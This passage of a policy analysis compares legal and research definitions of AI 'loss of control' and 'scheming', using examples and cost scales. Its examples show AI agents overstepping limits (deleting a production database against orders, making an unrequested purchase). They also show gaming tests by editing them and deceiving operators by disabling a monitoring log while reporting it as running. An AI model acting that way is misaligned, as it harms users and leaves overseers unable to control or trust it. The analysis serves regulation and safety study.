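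Limbs (D) and (E) depend on what people intended, which they often haven't written down. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. Limb (E) would cover this harmless behaviour because the agent was pursuing a goal its designers did not intend.

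Only limb (F) covers people losing the means to monitor or stop a system, and it overlaps with the bill's definition of scheming. Limb (G) is the only one that mentions harm, and it is narrow. The behaviour has to be unpredictable, so harm that testers had forecast might not qualify. The behaviour must also harm "humanity", which is not how people would usually describe an injury to one person.

The more natural reading of the bill is that disobedience alone meets the definition, because each of the first six limbs makes sense on its own and the bill joins all seven with "or". Developers could still argue from the word "otherwise" in limb (G) that the first six also cover only unpredictable and harmful behaviour.

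Under limbs (A) to (E), an episode counts as a loss-of-control scenario even if an operator stops the system a second after it misbehaves. These limbs describe disobedience, which may not lead to a loss of control in the usual sense. Congress could also require that the operator was unable to correct or stop the system promptly. That would exclude the trivial cases, but also some serious ones, since an agent can do great damage within a second.

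### Designers and operators who disagree

Four parts of the definition compare the system's behaviour with the instructions, rules or intentions of "human designers or operators". The designers are presumably the people who built the model and the operators the people who run it, but the bill defines neither word. A business that builds a service on someone else's model is probably an operator, but it is less clear whether a member of the public who uses that service is one too.

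Designers and operators can want different things. Suppose a developer's rules forbid its model to state the lethal dose of any medicine, but a poison centre instructs the model to give its nurses that figure. Answering would deviate from the designers' rule under limb (B), and refusing would disobey the operator under limb (A). Because the bill joins the limbs with "or", either response is a loss-of-control scenario. The Energy Department could avoid this by ranking the two sources of instruction, for example by treating an operator's instructions as valid only within limits set by the designers.

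One person's words and wishes can also conflict. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, use a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that separates four types of control:

- explicit control, in which the system follows direct orders literally;
- implicit control, in which it applies common sense to what an order means;
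- intention-based control, in which it works out what the person probably wants;
- delegated control, in which it does what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for an order.

An office manager might tell an agent to delete every file more than two years old, forgetting that the company must keep its tax records. An agent under explicit control would delete the tax records, while one under intention-based control would keep them. S. 2938 effectively requires both types of control. Limb (A) concerns instructions and limbs (D) and (E) concern intentions, so one of the limbs arguably applies whichever agent the manager has.

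Yampolskiy argues that literal obedience can be unsafe, and that complete explicit control is impossible because no system can obey the order "Disobey my orders". Giving a system more freedom to interpret orders makes it safer in some respects but harder to predict. Uuk and colleagues therefore consider only the developer's control, which they define as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. This definition removes the conflict between designers and operators, but it also excludes cases where an operator has lost all influence over a system and the developer still has some.

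The word "human" in S. 2938 creates a further gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems internally. If a supervising model instructs another model to stop and the second carries on, it has disobeyed an AI system, not a person. Limb (B) would apply if a human had made a rule that the second model must obey the first. Limb (F) might also apply because it covers oversight mechanisms of any kind.

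### American texts that leave the phrase undefined

Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act bill defines loss of control, although both list it as a critical safety incident. The missing definition matters less in SB 53, which excludes minor episodes by counting loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury.

The full entry on loss of control in the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act is "Loss of control of such model". The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) repeats the phrase without explaining it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post by a non-lawyer on the forum LessWrong, interprets the phrase as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. Under that interpretation, a developer would have to report the escape even if the model did nothing afterwards.

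This broad reading has some support. The bill drops SB 53's condition about death or injury, which suggests that its drafters wanted harmless cases reported. But the bill's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading control" of its developer or a user, and the drafters could have used those words again if they had wanted every evasion to be an incident. "Loss of control of such model" could also refer to theft of the model, but the bill already lists unauthorised access to weights separately.

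Congress could leave the definition to a regulator, but this has led to a long delay elsewhere. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises another proposal for federal oversight for relying on terms, including loss of control, that have no agreed meanings or tests. Under that proposal, a federal AI centre would develop the tests later, together with the companies it was testing. The institute compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report four years after Congress passed it.

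The Latta amendment is confusing in a different way. Its list of risks includes "loss of operational control over critical infrastructure", which refers to people losing control of something like a power grid or a water system, rather than of an AI system. For example, a hacker could take over a dam's floodgates using a model that follows every instruction. The dam's operators would have lost operational control even though the AI was still under the hacker's control.

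The next item in the U.S. House of Representatives amendment defines loss of control without using the term. It covers AI that could "substantially reduce" people's ability to oversee, evaluate, monitor, contain, disable or terminate it. These people may be developers, owners, operators, users, auditors or government bodies, but they must have the authority or responsibility to do these things. This specifies whose control matters better than S. 2938 does, because it excludes a thief, who has no such authority. The definition is also very broad. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes their abilities harder to evaluate, so the definition may already cover such models.

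The broad definition is less harmful in an antitrust exemption than it would be in a reporting law, because it mostly gives AI companies more freedom to warn one another.

### European and scientific definitions

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models gives developers guidance on complying with the AI Act. It defines loss of control as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). Losing any one of these abilities is enough to meet the definition. A second sentence says that the risk "may emerge" from sources including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals, so the definition does not require any of them.

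The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines loss of control much more narrowly, as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control" with "no clear path to regaining control". It also defines control itself, which few texts do, as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt its behaviour if it acts in unwanted ways.

The main text of the 2026 edition changed the last part of the definition, so that regaining control must now be "either extremely costly or impossible". The glossary still has the old wording. Some cases meet one version but not the other. Suppose copies of a model were spreading through one country's data centres, and engineers knew they could remove them all by switching off every centre for a week. The 2025 wording arguably excludes this case because there is a clear path to regaining control, but the 2026 wording includes it because that path would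 be extremely costly.

The change also makes the definition more useful for planning. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new wording and bases its framework on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". Emergency planners can prepare for an extremely costly recovery, for example by deciding in advance who may order a shutdown, but not for an impossible one.

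The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by an international group of scientists, companies and officials, has also changed. The 2025 version referred to "advanced AI systems such as AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at most tasks). In the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues dropped "such as AGI" and kept the phrase "no clear path to regaining control".

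The research organisation RAND defines loss of control as a situation in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences" (quoted in Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). This definition relies on oversight, which can exist without control, as when an engineer watches a reactor overheat after its controls have jammed. Control can also exist without oversight, since a guard asleep beside a machine's working off switch has control of the machine but is not overseeing it.

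### Comparing the definitions

Stix and her colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reviewed definitions of loss of control in policy documents and research. They found that the definitions differ in what the AI system must be able to do, whether they refer to control or oversight, and whether people could regain control. The table adds harm as a fourth point of comparison.

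| Text | Ability the system needs | What people lose | Must control be hard to regain? | Must harm follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | None | Obedience to instructions, rules or intentions; under limb (F), oversight or shutdown | No | Only under limb (G) |
| Latta amendment | None | The ability of people with authority to oversee, contain or stop the system | No; a substantial reduction is enough | No |
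| EU Code of Practice | None beyond being a general-purpose model | The ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | No | No |
| Safety Report, 2026 | General-purpose, and much more capable than the systems of early 2026 | Anyone's control | Yes | No |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | No longer tied to AGI | Human control | Yes | No |
| RAND | Autonomous and general-purpose | Adequate oversight | No | Yes, and it must be potentially catastrophic |

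Definitions in the wider literature vary even more in how capable an AI system must be. Some of the researchers whom Stix and colleagues reviewed refer to loss of control only in connection with artificial superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". If a law applied only to superintelligence, regulators would have nothing to count until the danger was extreme. S. 2938, by contrast, sets no minimum level of ability.

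A loss of control can be irreversible without being catastrophic. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that computer viruses have long been able to spread almost irreversibly and in large numbers without causing the internet to collapse. A model that only copied itself from server to server could meet the report's definition while being no more than a nuisance. It would count under RAND's definition only if the consequences could be catastrophic.

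People also disagree about whether loss of control is itself a harm. The more common view, as Barrett and colleagues describe it, is that loss of control creates a hazardous state that may lead to harm, as brake failure does in a car. On another view, it is a psychological harm that people should prevent whatever its consequences. If legislators adopted the second view, every loss of control would satisfy a law that required proof of harm, so the requirement would be redundant.

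### Whether loss of control already happens

Stix and colleagues looked most closely at the EU Code and the 2025 Safety Report, because both came out of long consultations with many experts. They concluded that whether loss of control is already happening depends on which of the two definitions is used. Their examples include an AI system that cheats to get a high score on a test and a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The Code's definition arguably covers both cases, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but the Safety Report's does not, because people easily regained control.

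The argument is sound for the Safety Report, which distinguishes loss of control from merely unintended behaviour. The report's new edition, published in February 2026, judged that current systems could not yet cause loss of control. The reading of the Code is more open to challenge. "Losing the ability" to direct a model reliably suggests that people once had that ability, but no large language model has ever followed instructions every time. A single failure also doesn't show that people have lost the ability. The Code's wording would fit better if the coding system kept ignoring its instructions after engineers tried to correct it.

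How a developer reads the Code matters in practice because loss of control is one of four systemic risks that the Code requires developers to assess. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the risk "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. They considered only systems that seek power and resist correction. Other researchers find that the Code's definition arguably covers things that have already happened. Both findings can be right because the two groups are assessing different things under the same name.

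Other industries have used the phrase for decades, and Stix and colleagues checked whether any of them had a definition that AI policy could borrow. They found none, because the meaning varied even within a single industry:

- In aviation it can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path, or that a remote pilot can no longer command a drone.
- In the nuclear industry it can mean a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, or the loss of a licensed radioactive source.
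- In defence it can mean that an enemy takes over a weapon, that someone steals information, or that there is a mishap in air combat.

The meanings used in other industries resemble the competing definitions for AI, so they don't settle the disagreement. A departure from the flight path is like the disobedience in S. 2938, because pilots can often recover from it. Chernobyl is closer to the Safety Report's definition, and a missing radioactive source is like a stolen model. These meanings also leave out the possibility that the system itself acts to bring about the loss of control, which Stix and her colleagues consider special about AI.

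Barrett and colleagues take a more general approach from safety engineering, which treats a system as safe while it stays within defined limits, called safety constraints. If a system has controls but still goes outside those limits, that counts as loss of control, even if every component worked as designed. This definition would exclude trivial faults, such as a chatbot breaking a rule about tone, because that rule is not a safety constraint. But someone must first write the constraints, which is hard for a general-purpose model that people use for millions of different tasks.

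### Six test cases

The next table applies the definitions to six cases. It combines the Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus because their definitions lead to the same results. The FRONTIER Act bill leaves its phrase undefined, so none of the six cases can be firmly classified under it.

| Case | S. 2938 | EU Code | Safety Report and Singapore Consensus | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a database against orders | Yes, (A) and (B) | Arguably | No; its user can stop it | Only if the loss could be catastrophic |
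| A model cheats on a test | Yes, (E) | Arguably | No | No |
| A chatbot breaks a style rule | Yes, (B) | Only on a very literal reading | No | No |
| A user talks a model out of its rules | Yes, (B) | Arguably | No; the user is directing it | Only if the model acts autonomously and the result could be catastrophic |
| A stolen model obeys the thief | Yes, (B) or (D), if it breaks its designers' rules or goes beyond their intended scope | Depends on which humans count | No; the thief controls it | Probably not |
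| An institution gradually hands decisions to AI | Probably not | Possibly | Possibly, if taking the decisions back would be extremely costly | Possibly |

The cheating model shows why S. 2938 includes goals in its definition of loss of control. Suppose a programmer tells a model to make its code pass a set of tests, and the model edits the tests so that any code passes. The model has followed the instruction literally, and there may have been no rule against the edit. But the programmer wanted working code, so the model pursued a different goal from the intended one.

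Cases like the style rule would be by far the most common. If a bank tells its chatbot never to use exclamation marks and the chatbot greets a customer with one, that is a deviation from a rule that an operator established, and S. 2938 has no exception for trivial rules. Limiting limb (B) to rules about safety or security would exclude such cases.

When a user jailbreaks a model by talking it out of its rules, the developer's rules fail, but a person remains in control because the model is doing what the user asks. This fits more naturally under misuse, but S. 2938 would also class it as loss of control. The bill requires the Energy Department's testers to use jailbreaking techniques at least as strong as those they expect in the real world. Every successful jailbreak in the laboratory could therefore be counted as a loss-of-control scenario, and a rise in the figures might reflect only an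 increase in the testers' skill.

Whether the theft of a model counts as loss of control depends on whose control matters. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that most writing on the subject never defines control, and that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. When a model is stolen, the thief gains the ability to direct, modify or shut down the copy, and the developer has no such ability. The Code refers only to "humans", which could mean the developer or everyone. The Safety Report's phrase "anyone's control" is clearer, and it excludes theft unless the thief also loses control of the copy.

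### Active and passive loss of control

The last case differs from the others because the AI system does nothing wrong. Suppose a welfare agency starts using a model to decide who receives housing benefit. In the first year, officials check every decision. The model makes few mistakes, so by the third year they check one in a hundred. By the sixth, the staff who knew how to decide a claim have retired, and the model handles too many claims for anyone to review them all. Officials could still switch the model off, but that would stop payments to a million tenants.

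The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "passive loss of control" for cases where people delegate important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or stop overseeing systems because they trust them and nobody requires checks. Research on automation bias gives this concern some support, as it has found many cases of people relying complacently on automated recommendations. Competition can add to the pressure to delegate, because a company or government that checks every decision may fall behind those that don't.

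In active loss of control, the AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what it is doing or making itself difficult to shut down. The report divides this form by whether someone intended it. A person who is malicious or believes AI should replace humanity might instruct a system to resist interference and ignore all later requests. Bengio and colleagues add that people who have become emotionally attached to AI systems may want to remove restrictions on them. Limb (F) of S. 2938 would cover a system that subverted its shutdown mechanism on instruction, because it applies whatever designers or operators intended.

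The more common concern is that a system undermines control without anyone intending it to, because its goals conflict with those of its developers or users. Most research deals with this unintentional, active form. The 2025 Safety Report said that passive loss of control had been studied particularly little, and the 2026 edition defines it in the glossary but omits it from the main discussion of loss of control. Uuk and colleagues also exclude it.

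The welfare agency's model satisfies none of the first six limbs of S. 2938, because it follows its instructions and rules, stays within its intended scope and does not interfere with its off switch. Limb (G) would apply only if the model behaved unpredictably and harmed humanity. The bill's definition therefore excludes a government agency's dependence on decisions that nobody there can check, even though it includes a chatbot's use of an unwanted exclamation mark. The EU Code might apply if "ability" means practical ability, since officials can switch the model off but may not be able to bear the consequences. The 2026 wording of the Safety Report fits the case better than the old wording, because the agency has a clear path to regaining control, but hiring and training the new staff it requires could be extremely costly.

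Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they don't require people to control the AI system directly. By this definition, the agency still controls housing benefit if the right tenants receive the right amounts and it can change the policy when the government changes. If it can no longer detect errors, its control has begun to fail, even though no AI system has taken control from it.

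This definition explains passive loss of control better than the legal texts do, but it would make a poor trigger for incident reports. The researchers say that loss of control, as they define it, has long been possible with AI far below superintelligence. The agency's control also declined over six years, with no single event to report. A regulator could learn more by asking the agency each year what share of decisions its officials check, how many errors they find, and how long it could keep paying tenants with the model switched off.

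## Degrees of loss of control

In November 2025, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed a scale with three degrees of loss of control. A yes-or-no definition would either put a deleted database in the same category as human extinction or exclude it. The scale is based on an event's severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm while it is unfolding.

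Suppose an AI system releases a virus. Shutting the system down would prevent further releases but would not end the epidemic, so the event could be highly persistent even if the shutdown was easy. Persistence covers the difficulty of stopping the event, not of repairing the damage. The researchers compare it to stopping a row of dominoes as it falls, rather than standing the fallen ones up again.

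The three degrees are:

- Deviation, in which an AI system causes some harm or inconvenience that people can easily contain. For example, a user told OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option for a purchase, and it bought the item without asking.
- Bounded loss of control, in which the damage is great and containing it is difficult but possible. For example, an AI system might escalate a military conflict until the two sides bomb each other.
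- Strict loss of control, in which the harm is permanent and as severe as it could be, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues don't think deviation should count as loss of control, and they reserve the term for the other two degrees. Their proposal therefore keeps a yes-or-no boundary but places it much higher than S. 2938 does. They argue that the EU Code of Practice should have a similar boundary, even though the Code's wording could cover the Operator purchase. The Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market, and one unwanted purchase does not. This is a good argument about the Code, but it doesn't apply to S. 2938, which has no such condition.

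### Where the boundaries come from

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They found 40 scenarios that explained in detail how an AI system could cause a bad outcome and that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, including the one in S. 2938. They then kept only those specific enough for them to estimate the economic cost, using either published figures for a similar event or their own rough calculation.

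Of the twelve remaining scenarios, four ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involved a war, a cyber theft, an economic collapse and the gradual manipulation of people's emotions.

To set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control, Stix and colleagues used a Department of Homeland Security study of events that could test the country's preparedness. *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011) sets minimum losses for some of these events, including $1 billion for a cyberattack on data. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation to about $1.4 billion. The adjusted figure is close to the $1 billion in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but it comes from a different source.

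DHS had several thresholds, and Stix and colleagues chose the highest economic one. Floods, hurricanes and wildfires qualify as national-level events once direct losses exceed $100 million. A cyberattack with physical effects qualifies if it causes $100 million in losses or a single death. If an AI system hacked a hospital's power supply, killing ten patients and causing $50 million in losses, the incident would be a national-level event under DHS's criteria. It would fall below the Apollo scale's threshold unless the researchers assigned a very high monetary value to the deaths.

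DHS also refused to give deaths a dollar value. It considered six types of harm, including injuries, psychological distress and environmental damage, and concluded that combining them into one measure was infeasible, but the Apollo scale does combine them. The DHS assessment covered only events with a distinct beginning and end, while Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem" with no clear starting point. DHS (2015) describes the assessment as ongoing, so the threshold may need updating for more than inflation.

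The upper boundary, between bounded and strict loss of control, is existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Stix and colleagues found no numerical definition of this in the literature, so the boundary on their graph is only illustrative.

### The scale in numbers

Stix and colleagues convert each cost into a score between 0 and 100:

score = 100 × log10(cost in dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

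An event that costs $1 scores 0, and one that costs $550 trillion, roughly their estimate for human extinction, scores 100. They use logarithms because the costs vary so widely. Since log10(5.5 × 10^14) is about 14.74, each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points:

- $100 million scores 100 × 8 / 14.74, or about 54.
- $1.4 billion scores 100 × 9.146 / 14.74, or about 62, which is the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control.
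- $30 billion scores 100 × 10.477 / 14.74, or about 71.

The next table applies the formula to six of the cost estimates.

| Scenario | Basis for the estimate | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system hacks into financial systems and steals money | The scenario mentions "billions of dollars" | $3 billion | 64 |
| An email assistant gradually makes its users anxious and distrustful | Medical costs if one more US adult in every hundred had an anxiety disorder | $6.32 billion a year | 66 |
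| AI systems managing electricity grids cause long blackouts | The value of the electricity that people in the US and EU would go without | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| Military AI systems escalate a conflict between the US and China | Published estimates for a conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| An AI system releases a pandemic virus | Deaths of 25–35% of the world's population, at $50,000 each | $120 trillion | 96 |
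| AI causes human extinction | The average of the world's total wealth and an estimate based on $50,000 per life | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

On a logarithmic scale, a rough estimate is often good enough. For the blackout scenario, the researchers assumed that 5–15% of electricity demand would go unmet for three months, at a cost of $10,000–15,000 per megawatt-hour. The total could range from about $0.8 trillion to $3.7 trillion, but the score would only vary from 81 to 85. The email scenario is much closer to the threshold, so its assumptions matter more. If anxiety disorders rose by 0.2 percentage points instead of one, the annual cost would be about $1.3 billion, and the scenario would fall below the threshold.

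Of the 12 scenarios, eight are bounded loss of control, four are strict loss of control, and none is deviation. A footnote gives the lowest cost as $30 billion, but the appendix puts the theft scenario at $3 billion. Even at $2 billion, the bottom of its range, the theft scores 63 and so does not count as deviation.

Stix and colleagues infer from this that the term "loss of control" does not cover events below the threshold. The evidence is weak because, as they acknowledge, most of the works they reviewed do not use the term. They also chose works about the implications of future AI progress. People writing on that subject have little reason to describe an unwanted purchase, so the absence of small events may only reflect the choice of works.

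Four scenarios, a third of the set, end in extinction. The researchers note that extinction is unusually easy to price, which made these scenarios more likely to pass their final filter, so the same share may not hold across all plausible scenarios. They do not estimate how likely any of the scenarios is.

### Problems with using cost

Stix and colleagues plot severity and persistence on separate axes but use the same cost estimate for both. Every scenario therefore lies on the graph's diagonal, and a single axis would show the same information.

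They defend this by arguing that harms which are harder to interrupt last longer and so cost more. Studies of blackouts, heatwaves and recessions support the link between duration and cost. But a harm can be brief and expensive. Suppose a trading agent causes $20 billion in losses in ten minutes, before the stock exchange halts trading and the agent's owner switches it off. That event would score 70 for persistence, while a model that copied itself between servers for years but did only $10 million of damage would score 47, despite being much harder to stop.

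Uuk and colleagues summarise bounded loss of control as high severity with low persistence. The trading agent would fit that description, but no scenario in Apollo's data can, because any scenario that scores high for severity automatically scores high for persistence. The summary also differs from the original definition, in which bounded loss of control is difficult to contain.

Putting a dollar value on deaths creates a more serious problem. Stix and colleagues use $50,000 per life for the pandemic scenario. At that value, an event would have to kill 28,000 people to reach $1.4 billion through deaths alone, so an AI system could kill 20,000 people and the result would still be a "deviation", a category for harm that is limited and easy to contain. At $10 million per life, 140 deaths would be enough to reach $1.4 billion. The researchers surely did not intend this, and they used the $50,000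 figure only for extinction and mass death. But anyone who applied the scale to real incidents would have to choose a value per life, and that choice could determine the degree assigned to an incident.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge many of these limitations. They say that none of the boundaries is exact, that cost may not be the perfect measure, and that severity and persistence are not always equivalent in economic terms. They suggest that other researchers could instead measure severity by the effects on people's health or wellbeing. Measuring persistence separately, for example by the time people need to stop the harm, would address the problem with the axes.

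A scale based on total cost would not help a regulator classify an event while it is still happening. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes a December 2025 incident in which an Amazon Web Services coding agent, assigned to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt the live environment, causing a 13-hour outage. The outage would have had to cost about $108 million an hour to reach $1.4 billion. An official who heard about it after one hour could not have known how long it would last or what it would cost in total, and so could not have known its degree.

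The scale is more useful for planning, because planners can work with assumed costs. A government could use it to decide how much to spend on preparing for a blackout, or which scenarios need an international response.

### Loss of control as a failure in a control loop

Safety engineers ask how control failed rather than how much damage followed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model of how accidents happen and the source of the safety constraints described in the previous section. It also describes STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method based on STAMP for finding dangers before an accident. Engineers use a companion method, CAST, to investigate past accidents.

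Both methods divide a system into control loops. In the basic loop that Thomas (2024) describes, a controller (a person or a machine) chooses commands based on its beliefs about the thing it controls. Engineers call these beliefs its process model. Actuators carry out the commands, and sensors supply feedback that helps the controller keep its beliefs up to date.

An accident can happen even if every part of the loop does what its designers specified. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during its descent, the movement produced false signals in the touchdown sensors. Engineers knew this would happen, but the software requirements didn't mention it, so the software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. According to Leveson and Thomas, looking for a broken component would not have revealed the problem, because the fault was in how the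 parts worked together.

STPA has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control loops, identify commands that could be unsafe, and work out why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe one might not take effect. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- the controller does not give it when it is needed;
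- the controller gives it when it is dangerous;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it lasts too long or ends too soon.

Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration problems to be especially hard to solve in AI systems, because these systems can act much faster than the people supervising them.

STPA separates hazards from losses much as the OECD separates hazards from incidents. STPA defines a hazard as a system state that would cause a loss under worst-case conditions. If a nuclear plant releases radioactive material and the wind carries it away from the nearest city, there is a hazard even if nobody gets hurt.

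### An AI agent managing a power grid

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to balance supply and demand on a regional grid. Human operators supervise it and can order it to stop. The company has set a safety constraint that the agent must not cut off more than 50 megawatts of demand without an operator's approval. One hot afternoon it cuts off 500 megawatts without asking, and the power stays off for three hours.

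At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the outage costs $15 million and scores 49 on the Apollo scale, which makes it a deviation. If the power had stayed off for 280 hours, the cost would have reached $1.4 billion and the outage would have counted as a bounded loss of control, even though neither the agent nor the operators' control over it had changed.

Under STAMP, the operators lost control as soon as the agent broke the safety constraint. In an STPA-style analysis, investigators would then ask why the operators did not prevent the cut or end it sooner. The table gives one possible failure in each part of the loop and a record that would reveal it.

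| Part of the loop | What might have gone wrong | What a regulator could check that day |
|---|---|---|
| The operators' model of the system | They believed that the agent could only recommend large cuts, but a software update had let it make them | The update log and the operators' manual disagree |
| Their commands | They waited 40 minutes for a manager's permission before ordering the agent to stop | The times of the alarm and the order |
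| The actuator | A network fault kept the order from reaching the agent | The control room's log shows the order leaving, but the agent's log does not show it arriving |
| The feedback | The operators' screen showed the cuts the agent had planned, not those it had made | Meter readings differ from the screen |
| The agent | It received the order but continued, because it was pursuing a different goal | The agent's log shows the order arriving, but the meters show no change |

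S. 2938 would probably treat all five cases as the same loss-of-control scenario, because the agent broke the company's rule about approval in each. But the cases need different remedies. The company can repair a network fault in an afternoon, but it may have to withdraw an agent that ignores orders to stop. If several companies reported the same fault in the feedback, a regulator could warn the others before they had an outage.

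A regulator can therefore apply the control-loop approach during an incident, but can apply the Apollo scale only once the total damage is known. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where an AI system operates, what resources it can use and what it has permission to do, and they do not base this advice on the three degrees. In the grid example, the company could remove the agent's technical ability to cut off more than 50 megawatts without an operator's approval. A regulator could check this limit before an incident.

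STPA can also turn a hazard into a rule for the company to follow. For example, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. Under that rule, the electricity company would have had to review the operators' procedures before it installed the update.

### Limits of the control-loop approach

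The evidence that STPA works for AI is still limited. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, but they are promoting the method. Simon Mylius applied it to a frontier AI system in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). According to Barrett and colleagues, his work showed that STPA can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss.

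Barrett and colleagues applied their framework to one hypothetical case, in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They considered only a simple loop in which people supervise a system containing AI during normal operation. They left out groups of interacting agents and AI systems that act as controllers, and say that nobody yet knows whether the approach would work for AI much more capable than people.

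The records may also be unreliable, because an agent that is trying to avoid oversight could falsify the feedback. The grid regulator would therefore need meter readings that the agent cannot alter. The approach also depends on constraints written in advance. Without the 50-megawatt limit, the regulator would have had no clear point at which control failed.

Many failures of control develop gradually. Drawing on Leveson's work, Barrett and colleagues describe how organisations become complacent after long periods without an accident, and how operators' beliefs about a system become outdated as it changes. They recommend regular audits to find such weaknesses before an event exposes them. An auditor could ask the grid operators each month what the agent is allowed to do and compare their answers with its settings.

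STPA does not produce the "likelihood" that S. 2938 asks the Energy Department to measure. Leveson and Thomas argue that traditional methods calculate probabilities by assuming that failures follow a statistical pattern, which does not hold for software or people. Such calculations can be badly wrong even for hardware. One manufacturer predicted that a dangerous fault in its aircraft batteries would occur once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The department could still use STPA to decide which failures to count, including lesser ones that might precede a disaster, but it would need other methods to estimate how often they happen.

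## Scheming and deception as legal categories

People who supervise an AI agent rely partly on what it tells them, so false reports can weaken their control even if the agent never disobeys an order to stop. Several US laws and bills treat such deception as an incident in its own right. S. 2938 calls it "scheming behavior". SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and the proposed FRONTIER Act refer to a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer. Representative Moran's proposed AI Incident Reporting Act covers behaviour "expressing" that a model is trying to evade human oversight or deceive people.

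### Scheming in S. 2938

The U.S. Senate bill defines scheming as behaviour by an AI system "to deceive human designers or operators". Its examples are hiding the system's "true capabilities and objectives" and attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. The word "including" introduces them, so other deceptions count too. The deception doesn't have to be serious or cause harm, so a stock-control agent that invented a single delivery record might qualify.

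The example about oversight and shutdown nearly repeats limb (F) of the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario, under which a system "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms". If an agent switches off the log its operators use to monitor it, then reports that the log is running, it has subverted oversight, which is a loss-of-control scenario, and has apparently deceived its operators, which is scheming. Loss-of-control scenarios and scheming are separate parts of the definition of an adverse AI incident.

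If the Energy Department's testers saw this in 12 of 1,000 runs and added the two categories together, they would report 24 incidents, or a rate of 2.4%. In fact only 1.2% of the runs went wrong. The correct calculation subtracts the overlap:

P(loss of control or scheming) = P(loss of control) + P(scheming) − P(both)

Here the calculation is 1.2% + 1.2% − 1.2% = 1.2%. The department could avoid double counting by counting each event once and recording every category it belongs to, but the bill doesn't require this. Failed attempts can also be counted twice. If a permission setting had stopped the agent from switching off the log, the episode could still count both as scheming and as an attempted loss-of-control scenario.

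The two categories don't overlap completely. An agent that openly refuses to shut down has subverted a shutdown mechanism, but it has not obviously deceived anyone.

### The deception trigger and its five elements

The deception trigger has identical wording in Counsel Stack's copy of California's SB 53, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a March 2026 amendment aligned some of New York's key definitions with California's. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act changes the trigger only slightly.

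California's trigger was originally broader. In July 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), it covered any use of deceptive techniques to subvert a developer's controls or monitoring outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour. By September, the bill also required the behaviour to show materially increased catastrophic risk. In its later analysis, the committee wrote that amendments had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, but it didn't list this change among those amendments.

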